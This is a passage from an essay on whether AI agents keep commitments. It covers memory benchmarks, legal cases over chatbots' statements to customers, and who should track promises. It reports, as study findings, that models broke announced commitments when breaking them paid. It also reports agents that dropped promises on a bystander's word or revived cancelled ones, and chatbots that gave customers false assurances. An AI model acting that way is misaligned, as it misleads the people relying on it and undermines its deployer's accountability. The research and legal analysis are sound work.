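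None of this tests statelessness directly, because the agent is still running when each task falls due. It is closer to the shop resending Monday's transcript on Thursday, and even then Dana couldn't be sure that the agent would act on it.

*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap between having information and acting on it can be. In its 1,265 tasks, a user mentions something in passing, the conversation moves on, and a later remark makes the earlier one important. For example, a taxi passenger who put a cello in the boot says an hour later that he has arrived. The model should mention the cello without being asked. These tasks test whether a model uses what it has been told, so they resemble Dana's allergy more than her price promise.

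When asked directly, GPT-4o recalled the earlier fact at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But as conversations grew to that length, the share in which it mentioned the fact unprompted fell from over 90% to under 40%. GPT-4o is an old model, and stronger ones do better. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 spoke up when it should in 94.9% of the shorter conversations. But it also often spoke up when it shouldn't. When the user had already dealt with the problem, it kept quiet only 43.9% of the time. An agent like this would probably remind Dana not to buy latex gloves, but it might keep reminding her after a doctor had ruled out the allergy.

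GPT-4.1 was much more likely to warn users who had asked for a warning. In tasks about keeping track of things like the cello, it warned the user 57.4% of the time if the user had only mentioned the fact, and every time if the user had also asked for a warning. If Dana had added "please warn me if I pick something with latex in it", an agent that still had her words would have been more likely to warn her.

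### What the record should contain

Adding a memory store does not necessarily solve these problems, because most stores only look up past text that resembles the present message. A search based on "I'd like some gardening gloves" could miss "I'm allergic to latex" because the two sentences are not much alike. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 scored 60.0% when it had the whole conversation and between 41% and 53% with three memory systems that rely on this kind of search. It scored slightly higher, at 62.3%, with a system that always kept important facts in view.

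Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, designed a store for things still to be done. Each entry has a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or cancelled). Ordinary program code tracks the statuses and checks the clock, while the model interprets the language. The store raised DeepSeek-Chat's score on PM-Bench from 67.7% to 82.9%, and a tiny Gemma model's from 4.2% to 66.2%. DeepSeek-Chat did worse with six ordinary memory systems than with no store.

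*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also separates keeping an intention from deciding when to act on it. The system scored between 70% and 76% with five older models. In one example, an agent is supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time. Two other memory systems retrieved the plan as soon as something related came up, and the agent proposed the call too early. After the user cancelled the call, one of those systems led the agent to propose it again.

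However, the two papers disagree about ordinary memory systems, which improved some models' scores in Bei and colleagues' tests. The starting points may have differed, since Zhao and Wu's agent could read the running conversation even without a memory store. Both papers use the same simulated week, which has only seven tasks that carry over from one day to the next. DeepSeek-Chat went from missing four of them to missing none, which is encouraging but limited evidence. When Bei and colleagues tested their system with two Claude models, they also gave it feedback from the scorer after each simulated day, which a shop's agent wouldn't normally get.

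### Letting go of a promise

An agent also has to notice when a promise no longer binds it. Wei and colleagues tested whether agents drop a promise if and only if the right person releases them. They wrote 1,440 episodes set in a company's chat channel. In a typical one, an assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once an agenda is final. Somebody may cancel the request before the agenda becomes final. The assistant always has the tool it needs. The researchers wrote the promise themselves, so every model started from the same words.

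The table shows how often each model went wrong when the company had no stated policy on who could cancel. A "bystander" is someone with no right to release the assistant from its promise, such as a colleague Alice hasn't authorised.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody cancelled | Carried out a promise after a valid release | Dropped a promise on a bystander's word, without asking Alice | Revived a cancelled promise on a bystander's word |
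|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 8% |

The first column overstates how forgetful some models are. One of the six types of task was to post an announcement, but nobody had supplied the text, so several models sensibly asked for it. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped no uncancelled promises of any other type. Llama really was forgetful, since it still dropped 57% of uncancelled promises when Wei and colleagues excluded the announcement task.

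The smallest Qwen model and Gemma often carried out promises after Alice had released them from those promises. Qwen typically acknowledged the cancellation, wrote that it wouldn't book the room, and then booked it a few turns later when the agenda was final. The amnesiac from earlier had a similar problem because his notebook listed the promise but not the release, but here the release was still in the conversation.

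Larger models made the opposite mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol dropped Alice's promise 83% of the time when a colleague directly told it to cancel, but nearly always checked with Alice when the colleague only hinted that the room wasn't needed. It could recognise that Alice's view mattered, but it seems to have treated a direct instruction from anyone as sufficient. In Dana's case, a message from someone else in her household might be enough to make her lose the price.

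Wei and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions saying who may cancel a promise. Under their strictest scoring, this raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 50% to 81% and the larger Qwen's from 35% to 63%. But it didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out promises they had been released from, and it made GPT-6 Luna do so more often, from 21% to 49%.

Another experiment helps to explain why. After every message, the researchers gave the models a note listing each open promise and the person it was owed to. The models then obeyed bystanders less often, but Gemma carried out 74% of the promises Alice had released it from, up from 53%, apparently because the note still listed them as open. When the note also recorded releases, the figure fell to 32%. A record of what an agent owes can therefore do harm if nobody updates it.

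Finally, Wei and colleagues let the agents keep a ledger of their promises. Without a policy, four of the five models tested almost stopped carrying out promises they had been released from. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 67% to 6%, for example, and Gemma's from 53% to 4%. Llama recorded the releases but often didn't act on its entries. The ledger also introduced a new error. Without a rule about who could release a promise, the models recorded a bystander's cancellation as a valid release in 42% to 85% of cases, and then acted on the false entry.

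The ledger worked best together with the policy. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose from 49% with the policy alone to 83% with both. The other four models improved by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the first entry in each ledger, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would record its promise on its own. The unanchored promises in Tang and colleagues' tests suggest that it sometimes wouldn't.

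### Breaking a promise because it pays

In the tests described so far, a model gained nothing by failing. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined commitments that a model could easily keep but might profit from breaking. Nine models played six one-round games in which players announce a move publicly and then choose their actual move privately.

In one game, five diners agree to split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and is worth $5 to the person who eats it, and an expensive one costs $8 and is worth $10. Suppose all five announce that they will order the cheap dish. If they all do, each is $3 better off. If one orders the expensive dish instead, the bill rises from $10 to $16 and everyone's share from $2 to $3.20. That diner is $6.80 better off, and the others only $1.80 each.

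On average, the models departed from the move they had announced in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain without making the group worse off, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when it could gain only by making the group worse off, as in the restaurant.

Forgetting can't explain the broken promises, because the announcement was in the same prompt as the choice. In most cases, the reasons models gave for their choices showed little awareness of breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing the payoff without reflection or intent to deceive. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model's failure to mention the announcement is fairly weak evidence that it was unaware of breaking a promise.

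It is also doubtful that the models had promised anything. The researchers chose the announcements and told each model that it had made one. They also told it that its goal was to maximise its payout, and never told it that announcements were binding. A person given these instructions in a card game might reasonably regard the announcement as a bluff. Shi and colleagues argue that models which break announcements assigned to them would probably break their own too. That doesn't follow, since someone may ignore a commitment that others made in his name and still keep his own word.

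Still, better memory wouldn't remove one danger the study identifies. If Dana's shop told its agent to maximise revenue, the agent might quote the higher price on Thursday even with Monday's promise in its context.

### Why a good score is not an obligation

To score any of these tests, researchers have to decide what the right answer is. Wei and colleagues assume that their rules about release are correct, and PM-Bench's software generates a list of which tasks are due and when. A score measures how closely a model's behaviour matches these answers, so it can't be evidence that the model owes anyone that behaviour. A model could score perfectly without having any obligations, just as an alarm clock can ring on time every day without owing anyone anything. Nor would a low score show that a model has no obligations, since a borrower who never repays a loan still owes the money.

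People who disagree about whether AI systems can have obligations could therefore accept every number above. Someone who thinks a chatbot's words bind nobody would say that the small models produced misleading sentences in nearly half of their replies, while someone who thinks the agent speaks for the shop would worry about the obligations the shop had taken on. In Singh's scheme, an assistant that forgets Alice's room has violated a commitment, but only because the scheme already lists the assistant as a debtor.

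The results are more relevant to Fleig-Goldstein's view that a system shows commitment by how it adapts when its limits change. Tang and colleagues came close to testing this when they told models what their runtime could do but gave no advice. Given this information, small models without tools made far fewer false promises, which is the kind of adaptation he means. But they still failed in a quarter of replies, and when they had a scheduler, similar information didn't lead them to anchor more of their promises. On his view, this is patchy evidence of commitment at best. GPT-6.1 Sol's behaviour looks more like commitment, although a test of single replies can't show whether it would accept criticism and do better next time.

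The tests can also help apply Vranas's principle that "ought" implies "can", because Tang and colleagues' method identifies many impossible promises as soon as the agent makes them. Anyone can now run the same check before deploying an agent to customers, so it will be harder for a business to tell a misled customer that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

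## Whom does the law hold to an AI agent's commitments?

Suppose Dana pays Thursday's price for the raincoat and sues the shop for the difference. A court could rule on her case without settling whether an AI agent can make promises, because it only has to decide whether a person or company owes her money. The few courts that have ruled on what a business's AI system told a customer have relied on quite different areas of law.

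### The airline and its chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for flying there from Vancouver. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions, applied for the reduced rate within a week, and was still emailing the airline about it the following February.

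Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and found the suggestion remarkable. In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

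Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract, and did not enforce the chatbot's promise. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that reasonable reliance on this information caused a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

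Damages for misrepresentation aim to put people in the position they would have been in if nobody had misled them. Rivers awarded interest, fees and C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what he calculated the bereavement fares would have cost. His arithmetic contains two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour. An order to honour the chatbot's offer would have led to about the same amount.

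In Dana's case, the two approaches could give different results because she was hesitating on Monday. If she would have bought the coat that day without the agent's assurance, relying on it cost her the price rise. If not, she probably lost nothing by relying on it, and she would need a legally enforceable promise.

A misrepresentation claim also fits some broken commitments better than others. If nothing in the shop's software could hold a price, the agent misled Dana when it said it would hold one. But if the software could hold the price and someone deleted the entry on Wednesday, the agent's statement may have been accurate on Monday. Dana would then do better to argue that the shop broke a contract.

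Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had written because Moffatt had kept a screenshot. When the airline received it, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The decision mentions no log from Air Canada, which didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was. Gaps in the airline's evidence counted against it on other points. It relied on contract terms that it never produced. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that it had no evidence of a different fare and accepted the figure of about $380 each way that an employee had given Moffatt by phone. A shop that had lost its record of Monday's chat might face a similar inference, but Dana would be in a much weaker position if she had no copy either.

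The decision carries limited weight. Barry Sookman (2024), a lawyer, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on people's liability for tools they had programmed in advance. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other academics, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) calls the decision low-level and its analysis of the problem rather superficial. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing.

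### Later rulings in Germany and China

A higher court has since rejected a similar defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case about two German doctors whose company had a chatbot on its website. A consumer organisation sued under unfair competition law and alleged that the chatbot had falsely told consumers the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and held the doctors responsible as managing directors, whatever data had gone into it. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling may not be final.

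DLA Piper thinks the two cases may be part of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell people, even when the companies have not been careless. Rivers's reasoning was narrower, since he found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. Neither case involved a commitment to do something, because one chatbot described a refund policy and the other described two doctors.

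CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes in detail a Hangzhou Internet Court case that involved a promise by an AI app. A man asked the general-purpose app about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it responded that the information was correct and that he would receive 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. It also suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company behind the app there for 9,999 yuan.

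In December 2025, the court held that nobody had made him a binding promise. Under Chinese law, an AI system isn't a legal subject and can't express a binding intention of its own. The court couldn't attribute the promise to the company either, because the app was not the company's agent, representative or messenger, and there was no evidence that the company had used it to convey an intention to pay. The court also thought the man could not reasonably have relied on the promise, because such systems produce uncertain, probabilistic output. It found that the company had taken reasonable care over accuracy, partly because it had displayed clear warnings. Neither side appealed.

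This ruling doesn't mean that Dana would lose. The court limited its finding on attribution to the circumstances of the case, and the company was offering a general text service with no obvious connection to compensation payments. A shop that puts an agent on its website to quote prices arguably uses it to tell customers what the shop will charge. Another of the court's reasons, Sixth Tone reports, was that the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions for it. The shop would find it harder to deny that it had authorised its agent to state prices, though perhaps no harder to deny that it had authorised price holds. The point about reliance is more worrying for Dana, especially if the chat window warned her that the agent makes mistakes.

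### The dealer that took back its offer

The case most like Dana's never reached a ruling. BMW Toronto's chatbot offered to buy back Zack Giacomelli's 2021 BMW X3, which had significant problems. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which draws on a report by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, describes how the dealer then called him to revoke the offer. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) adds that the chatbot, called Quinn, had offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car, and had booked an appointment to complete the transaction. The dealer said Quinn had confused the loan balance with the purchase price, but reinstated the offer after CBC contacted it.

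Ontario's used-car dealers' association (UCDA) doubts that the dealer had to do so. In *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, it argues that there was never a contract. (OMVIC is the body that registers car salespeople in Ontario.) Giacomelli had answered Quinn's offer by asking for more money, and a counter-offer counts as a rejection. A salesperson then withdrew the offer and proposed $20,000. A buyer or seller can generally withdraw an offer by telling the other side before they accept it. The association has an interest in this conclusion, but its argument would work equally well if a human had made the offer.

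The same rule causes trouble for Dana. The agent told her the price would hold until Friday, but in common-law countries such as Canada and England, a seller can usually withdraw even an offer with a stated deadline unless the customer gave something in return for keeping it open. The shop might then argue that Thursday's higher quote withdrew Monday's offer. That argument could work even though the agent had no record of Monday's offer, because contract law looks mainly at how words would strike a reasonable customer.

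Dana would probably do better under German law, which normally binds a seller to an offer until its stated deadline. In most American states, a merchant who gives a signed written assurance that an offer will stay open is similarly bound, but for no more than three months. A court might first have to decide whether a message composed by an AI agent counts as signed by the shop.

### Attributing the agent's words to the shop

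These arguments assume that the agent's message was the shop's offer. Contract law supports that assumption fairly easily, because what matters is how an offer appears to the other side, and nobody at the shop needs to have had Dana's raincoat in mind. People buy train tickets from machines on this basis every day. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what it did.

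Somebody set the ticket machine's fare beforehand, however, while nobody at the shop wrote or approved its AI agent's offer to hold the price. The law of agency looks useful here because it deals with people who negotiate for others and sometimes exceed their authority.

A shop assistant has actual authority if the shop has given him permission to do what he does. He has apparent authority if the shop's own conduct gives customers good reason to think he has permission. A shop that puts an assistant behind the counter and lets him discuss prices may therefore be bound by a discount it had privately told him not to give. Green and Michel's account of speaking by proxy didn't settle what happens when a machine exceeds its authority, and applying apparent authority to AI would fill that gap. Dana could enforce an ordinary price hold against the shop without seeing the agent's instructions, but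 she couldn't enforce an offer of the coat for one dollar, because she ought to realise it was a mistake.

Agency law also generally treats a business as knowing what its agents learn in the course of their work. If Dana had told a human assistant about her allergy on Monday, a court might treat the shop as knowing about it on Thursday, even if a different assistant served her. It would be odd if the shop could avoid this by using software that starts each session afresh. A court could reach the same result by treating Dana's message as one the shop itself received.

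But agency in law is a relationship between two persons, and an AI system is not a legal person. The Hangzhou court gave this as one reason the app couldn't make a binding promise. A human agent agrees to act for someone and can be liable for disobeying instructions. If he claims authority he doesn't have, the customer can often sue him too. An AI agent has no money to pay the customer, and the proposal to let AI systems run companies with assets, called A-corps, is not law anywhere. Actual authority is also hard to apply to an AI agent, because it depends partly on what the agent reasonably understood the shop to want. A court would have to decide whether the wording of a prompt, or the presence of a pricing tool, gave a language model permission to hold a price.

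Courts can avoid these difficulties by calling the agent a tool, as Rivers more or less did. They would still need something like apparent authority to decide which of its statements bind the shop. I suspect they will borrow the parts of agency law that protect customers and leave out the parts that require the agent to be a person.

### When one company builds the model and another uses it

Dana's contract, if she has one, is with the shop. The company that trained the model didn't offer to sell her a raincoat, so it wouldn't normally owe her Monday's price. It may owe the shop something under their own agreement, but the shop couldn't use that as a defence against Dana. DLA Piper warns that businesses may be unable to avoid liability by arguing that a developer or vendor is solely responsible for what their chatbots tell people.

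Claims for harm can reach beyond the shop to the companies that supplied its AI system. If Dana had a reaction to the latex gloves in California, she could sue, and a state law, AB 316, would bar defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule applies from 1 January 2026, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026*. Defendants can still dispute what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault was theirs. The shop might say that its memory provider lost the allergy record, while the provider might say that the shop never connected the memory store properly. AB 316 doesn't determine which of them should win.

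The EU's AI Act instead divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and then market it or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their authority. A shop can be both. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a business which has developed a chatbot with its own branding counts as a provider, even if it depends on the model's developer for some of the technical means to comply. So a shop that named its agent "Raincoat Helper" and added its own logo might have duties it thought belonged to an AI company. One of these, in force since 2 August 2026, is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI.

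### Rules about records and callbacks

No general rule in the AI Act or in California's new customer service law would have required Dana's shop to record the price promise. The closest provisions cover other businesses or other kinds of record, and data protection law tends to discourage keeping such records.

| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
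| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | The same dates |
| California's AB 1609 | Businesses with over $500 million in annual US revenue | Try in good faith to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment | 1 January 2027, by California's default rule |
| GDPR | Most organisations that handle personal data in the EU or sell to people there | Keep no more personal data than necessary, and erase it in certain cases | Since May 2018 |

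In 2026, legislators postponed the dates on which the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the earlier date for the uses listed in Annex III and the later one for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness and the pricing of life and health insurance among the Annex III areas. Ordinary customer service in a shop is not an Annex III area. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system that a business was already using before the relevant date, unless the business significantly changes its design.

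Suppose an insurer's agent prices health insurance and promises a customer in January 2028 that her quote will hold until September. *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't mention commitments to customers or require anyone to make the logs available to the agent in later sessions, so the insurer could have a complete log while the agent has no record of the promise.

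The insurer might no longer have the log by September. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the Act's text, which requires providers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. An insurer that treated the minimum as enough could delete January's log in July. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so it also matters where the conversation is stored. If the model's developer keeps nothing after each call, the deployer may hold the only copy.

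California's law on customer service chatbots comes closer to imposing a duty to follow up. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives the full text of the law, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. If a customer asks for a person during business hours, a large business must either make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her a specific time, within one business day, when someone will call or connect with her. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) shows that an earlier draft allowed only five minutes.

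Tang and colleagues found customer service agents promising that a colleague would call, though the agents had no way to ask a colleague to do so. A large business that lets its agent do this in California now has a legal reason to connect the agent to an appointment system. But the law doesn't require the person who calls to have read the chat, so Dana might get her call on time and still have to explain about the raincoat from the beginning. The law also doesn't cover checks on a parcel or callbacks that an agent offers without a request. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers can't sue under it, but they keep any claims they have under other laws.

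### When the law requires forgetting

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than that purpose requires. People can also have their data erased in some circumstances. Suppose Dana's shop were in Europe and its agent had saved this note on Monday: "Dana is allergic to latex. Raincoat at today's price until Friday." Both sentences are personal data, but the shop may have to treat them differently.

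Information about health gets special protection, and the shop would probably need Dana's explicit consent to store her allergy. If she withdrew her consent on Tuesday and asked for the allergy to be deleted, the shop would normally have to delete it. It would have a better case for keeping the price until Friday, because it needs that record to give her the price it promised. It might also keep the record for a while afterwards in case of a legal dispute. If the agent has stored everything in one paragraph, somebody has to rewrite the note to remove the allergy. It would be easier to give the price hold its own entry, containing only the item, the price, the deadline and an identifier for Dana's account.

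Dana might instead ask the shop to delete everything it has on her. That request does not obviously release the shop from its promise, and she may not realise that the price hold is in the same file. Before deleting the file, the shop should ask whether she still wants the raincoat at Monday's price.

For high-risk systems, the same log entry can fall under both a duty to keep it and a duty to erase it. Suppose the insurance customer asks in March for her January conversation to be erased. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs gives way where data protection law provides otherwise, but the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed to comply with a legal obligation. Each law therefore defers to the other. The most sensible reading is probably that the insurer can keep the log for as long as the AI Act requires, but shouldn't fill it with medical details it doesn't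 need. This could change, since the EU is also considering amendments to the GDPR. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that these were still under negotiation when the AI Act's new dates became law.

Article 26 contains an example of deleting data while keeping a record of what happened. Police who use a high-risk system to search recorded footage for a suspect's face must in most cases obtain authorisation within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to the search, but they must still document in the police file that they used the system. After Friday, Dana's shop could similarly delete her details and record only that it made and honoured a price hold.

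Dana could still keep her own record of the promise, such as a discount code or a screenshot, because the GDPR generally doesn't apply to records people keep for purely personal purposes.

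## Who should have the duty to remember?

Courts in Canada and Germany have held businesses responsible for what their chatbots told people, but neither court had to decide who should have kept track of a promise. If Dana's agent can't remember the raincoat, the duty to remember it might shift to the people around the agent. This idea can be understood in several ways, and Dana's rights depend on which we choose.

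### What "shifts" could mean

The shop could have taken over the agent's duty when the session ended, much as the buyer of a business may take over its debts, but only if the agent had a duty on Monday. If an AI system can't have obligations, there was no duty to transfer. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* makes a similar point about groups. To take up the slack is to bear a burden that someone else should have borne, so the paper calls it a category error to talk of slack in a group like "polluters", which isn't an agent. The shop may still have a duty to remember Dana's price, but that duty would need its own basis.

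Even if the agent did have a duty, saying that the duty is transferred doesn't settle who receives it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories where a generative AI system had contributed to a harm. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that the system wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. In a story about a leaked manuscript, three participants divided the fault the same way at first but gave different answers the second time.

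| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant A | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second answer, participant B | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer, participant C | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant A gave the system's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Participant C blamed the company less than before and the victim two and a half times as much.

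About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. When they answered again without the system on the list, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed it (73%). In 26 of 95 answers (27%), one or both of them received more than they would have if the remaining shares had simply been scaled up. Some of these changes may just be second thoughts, because no comparison group answered twice with the system still on the list. The stories were also about accidental harm, not promises. Still, the victim and the user were different people in the experiment, whereas Dana is both, so blame that went to either of them would go to her.

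Or perhaps nothing shifts, because the promise was the shop's from the start. This follows if the agent speaks for the shop, whether or not AI systems can have obligations. The duty to remember is then just the precaution that anyone with a poor memory should take when making a promise. But the shop can deny that it promised anything if it never allowed the agent to hold prices.

Deploying the agent might also create a new duty. By putting an agent on its website to discuss prices, the shop invites customers to rely on what it writes, so the shop should take reasonable care that they can do so safely. This duty arises even if the agent can't owe anything and has no authority to make promises.

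Scanlon's Principle M, which Lee reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*, covers some of these cases. Roughly, A may not get B to do something by leading B to expect that A will do something in return, if A doesn't intend to do it and can foresee that B will suffer a significant loss. The principle would condemn a shop that knows its agent offers impossible price holds and leaves it running because the offers bring customers back. A duty of care would have to cover more cases, because the principle wouldn't condemn a shop that didn't know about the offers, and an extra $20 for a raincoat may not be a significant loss.

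If the shop notices the problem in time, what it owes Dana depends on whether it made a promise or only had a duty of care. Suppose an employee reads Monday's chat on Tuesday and emails Dana to say that the agent can't hold prices. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, explains that Scanlon's Principle F requires people to do what they promised, while his other principles allow a warning instead. So if the shop made a promise, Dana can still demand Monday's price. If it had only a duty of care, the email may be enough, unless she has already turned down a cheaper coat elsewhere.

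These two grounds are compatible. On the simplest view, a price hold the shop authorised is the shop's promise, and the duty of care covers whatever else its agent offers.

### Five tasks

Remembering a promise to a customer involves several jobs, which can be split among different parties. Someone has to prevent promises that nobody can keep, disclose what the system will forget, record the promise, retrieve it when it falls due, and perform it or repair the damage. The table shows who should do each job for Dana's raincoat if the shop's agent has no memory store, if the shop runs its own memory store, and if the shop rents one from another company and it fails.

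| Task | No store | Shop's own store | Rented store that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent impossible promises | Shop, helped by the developer | Shop | Shop |
| Disclose what the system will forget | Shop | Shop | Provider to the shop, shop to Dana |
| Record the promise | Shop, for example by sending Dana a dated code | Shop, through its agent | Shop sends the entry, provider keeps it |
| Retrieve it on Thursday | Dana, if she agreed to bring the code | Shop | Provider, with the shop as backup |
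| Perform or repair | Shop | Shop | Shop, which may claim from the provider |

When an agent has no memory store, prevention matters most. Before Dana arrives, the shop can find out what its agent can't do. The model often can't find this out. Tang and colleagues point out that businesses give it a list of tools but almost never specify whether it will run again after the conversation. An employee can still make up for the missing store by reading Monday's transcript on Tuesday and entering the discount by hand.

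If the shop keeps its own records, it can fail in more ways, such as saving the price without the deadline. These mistakes are all its own, so it can't blame anyone else for them.

Now suppose the shop rents a data store, the agent saves the promise correctly, and the provider loses it on Wednesday night. According to the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-210*, which covers sales of goods, "No delegation of performance relieves the party delegating of any duty to perform". That rule is about contracts, but the moral case for holding the shop to its promise seems at least as strong, since Dana didn't choose the provider and may never have heard of it. The provider let down the shop, and the two can settle who pays in the end.

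They need evidence to settle that argument. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts rely mainly on a complete, timestamped log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and changes to the system's state. A log with a successful save on Monday and an empty result on Thursday suggests that the provider is at fault. If the agent never called the data store, the shop is at fault.

### The case for and against each party

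The shop is the strongest candidate for the duty on almost every ground. It controls the agent's instructions, tools and records, it knows (or can find out) what the agent will forget, it profits from the sale, and it invited Dana to ask. The shop with the best defence would be a very small one that rents a packaged agent, has never seen its instructions, and learns only from a customer's complaint that the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. We might blame that shop less, and it may have a fair complaint against the vendor. But it still chose to let software talk to its customers, and Dana had no say in that choice.

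The developer controls how readily the model makes promises, and it knows better than any shop that its models start each call with no memory of earlier calls. But it can't see what each shop has agreed to honour. A request may mention a pricing tool without showing whether the manager would honour a week-long price hold. In the simplest setup, the developer doesn't even keep the conversation. To monitor promises more closely, it would have to read many customers' chats, and most customers would dislike that more than a forgotten discount.

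Benefit and ability to pay may help us choose between parties that are already involved, but they are weak grounds for bringing one in. This is a problem for the argument that developers should have the duty because they earn money from every call and can afford to put things right. *Filling Collective Duty Gaps* has a good counterexample to this sort of argument. In 1979, an Air New Zealand jet crashed into Mount Erebus in Antarctica and killed 257 people. Even if Qantas had been much richer and had gained passengers from the crash, it wouldn't have owed support to the victims' families.

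The developer's duties are therefore general. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue that developers should honestly document what their systems can and can't do and design them to need few permissions, while the businesses that deploy them should decide what an agent may do and give people real power to overrule it. This division works well for promises. Training a model to check its tools before it promises something "until Friday" is the developer's job, because no shop can do it.

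A memory provider controls whether an entry survives, but it usually doesn't know which entries are promises. It also invites the shop, rather than Dana, to rely on it. It owes the shop an accurate account of how its store behaves, which can be surprising. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes how AI companions and assistants keep records about their users. One system, pulse, prompts the model to revise any record unchanged for 30 days. This might suit a description of someone's mood, but a one-year guarantee should keep the same wording all year.

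Dana knows about the promise, gains the most from it, and could take a screenshot. But she can't see or change what the shop stores, and the agent gave her no reason to think she needed to take one. *Acting with AI* would make a user's responsibility depend on whether she controlled or knowingly approved the means an agent chose. In its example, someone asks an agent to arrange meetings and a chance to speak at Davos, and the agent commits them to a five-figure sponsorship. The general request shouldn't count as permission for the sponsorship. Dana had even less control, since she only hesitated over a raincoat.

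### Promise theory and the software in the middle

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar result through promise theory, which describes any independent actor by what it signals about its own behaviour. Even the shape of a door handle is a "promise", because it signals that the handle opens the door. The theory's basic rule is that no agent can promise anything on another's behalf. Burgess derives the Downstream Principle from this rule, under which whoever receives a service is responsible for deciding whether to accept it, and for finding a second source if the first might fail.

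He then follows a request through an AI agent. The coordinating software, which he calls the agent, sends the request to a language model. The model returns text, and the software decides whether to act on it, which tools to call, and whether to accept what they return. So the software is responsible if it uses an unsuitable sentence from the model, and it should reject false results from a tool.

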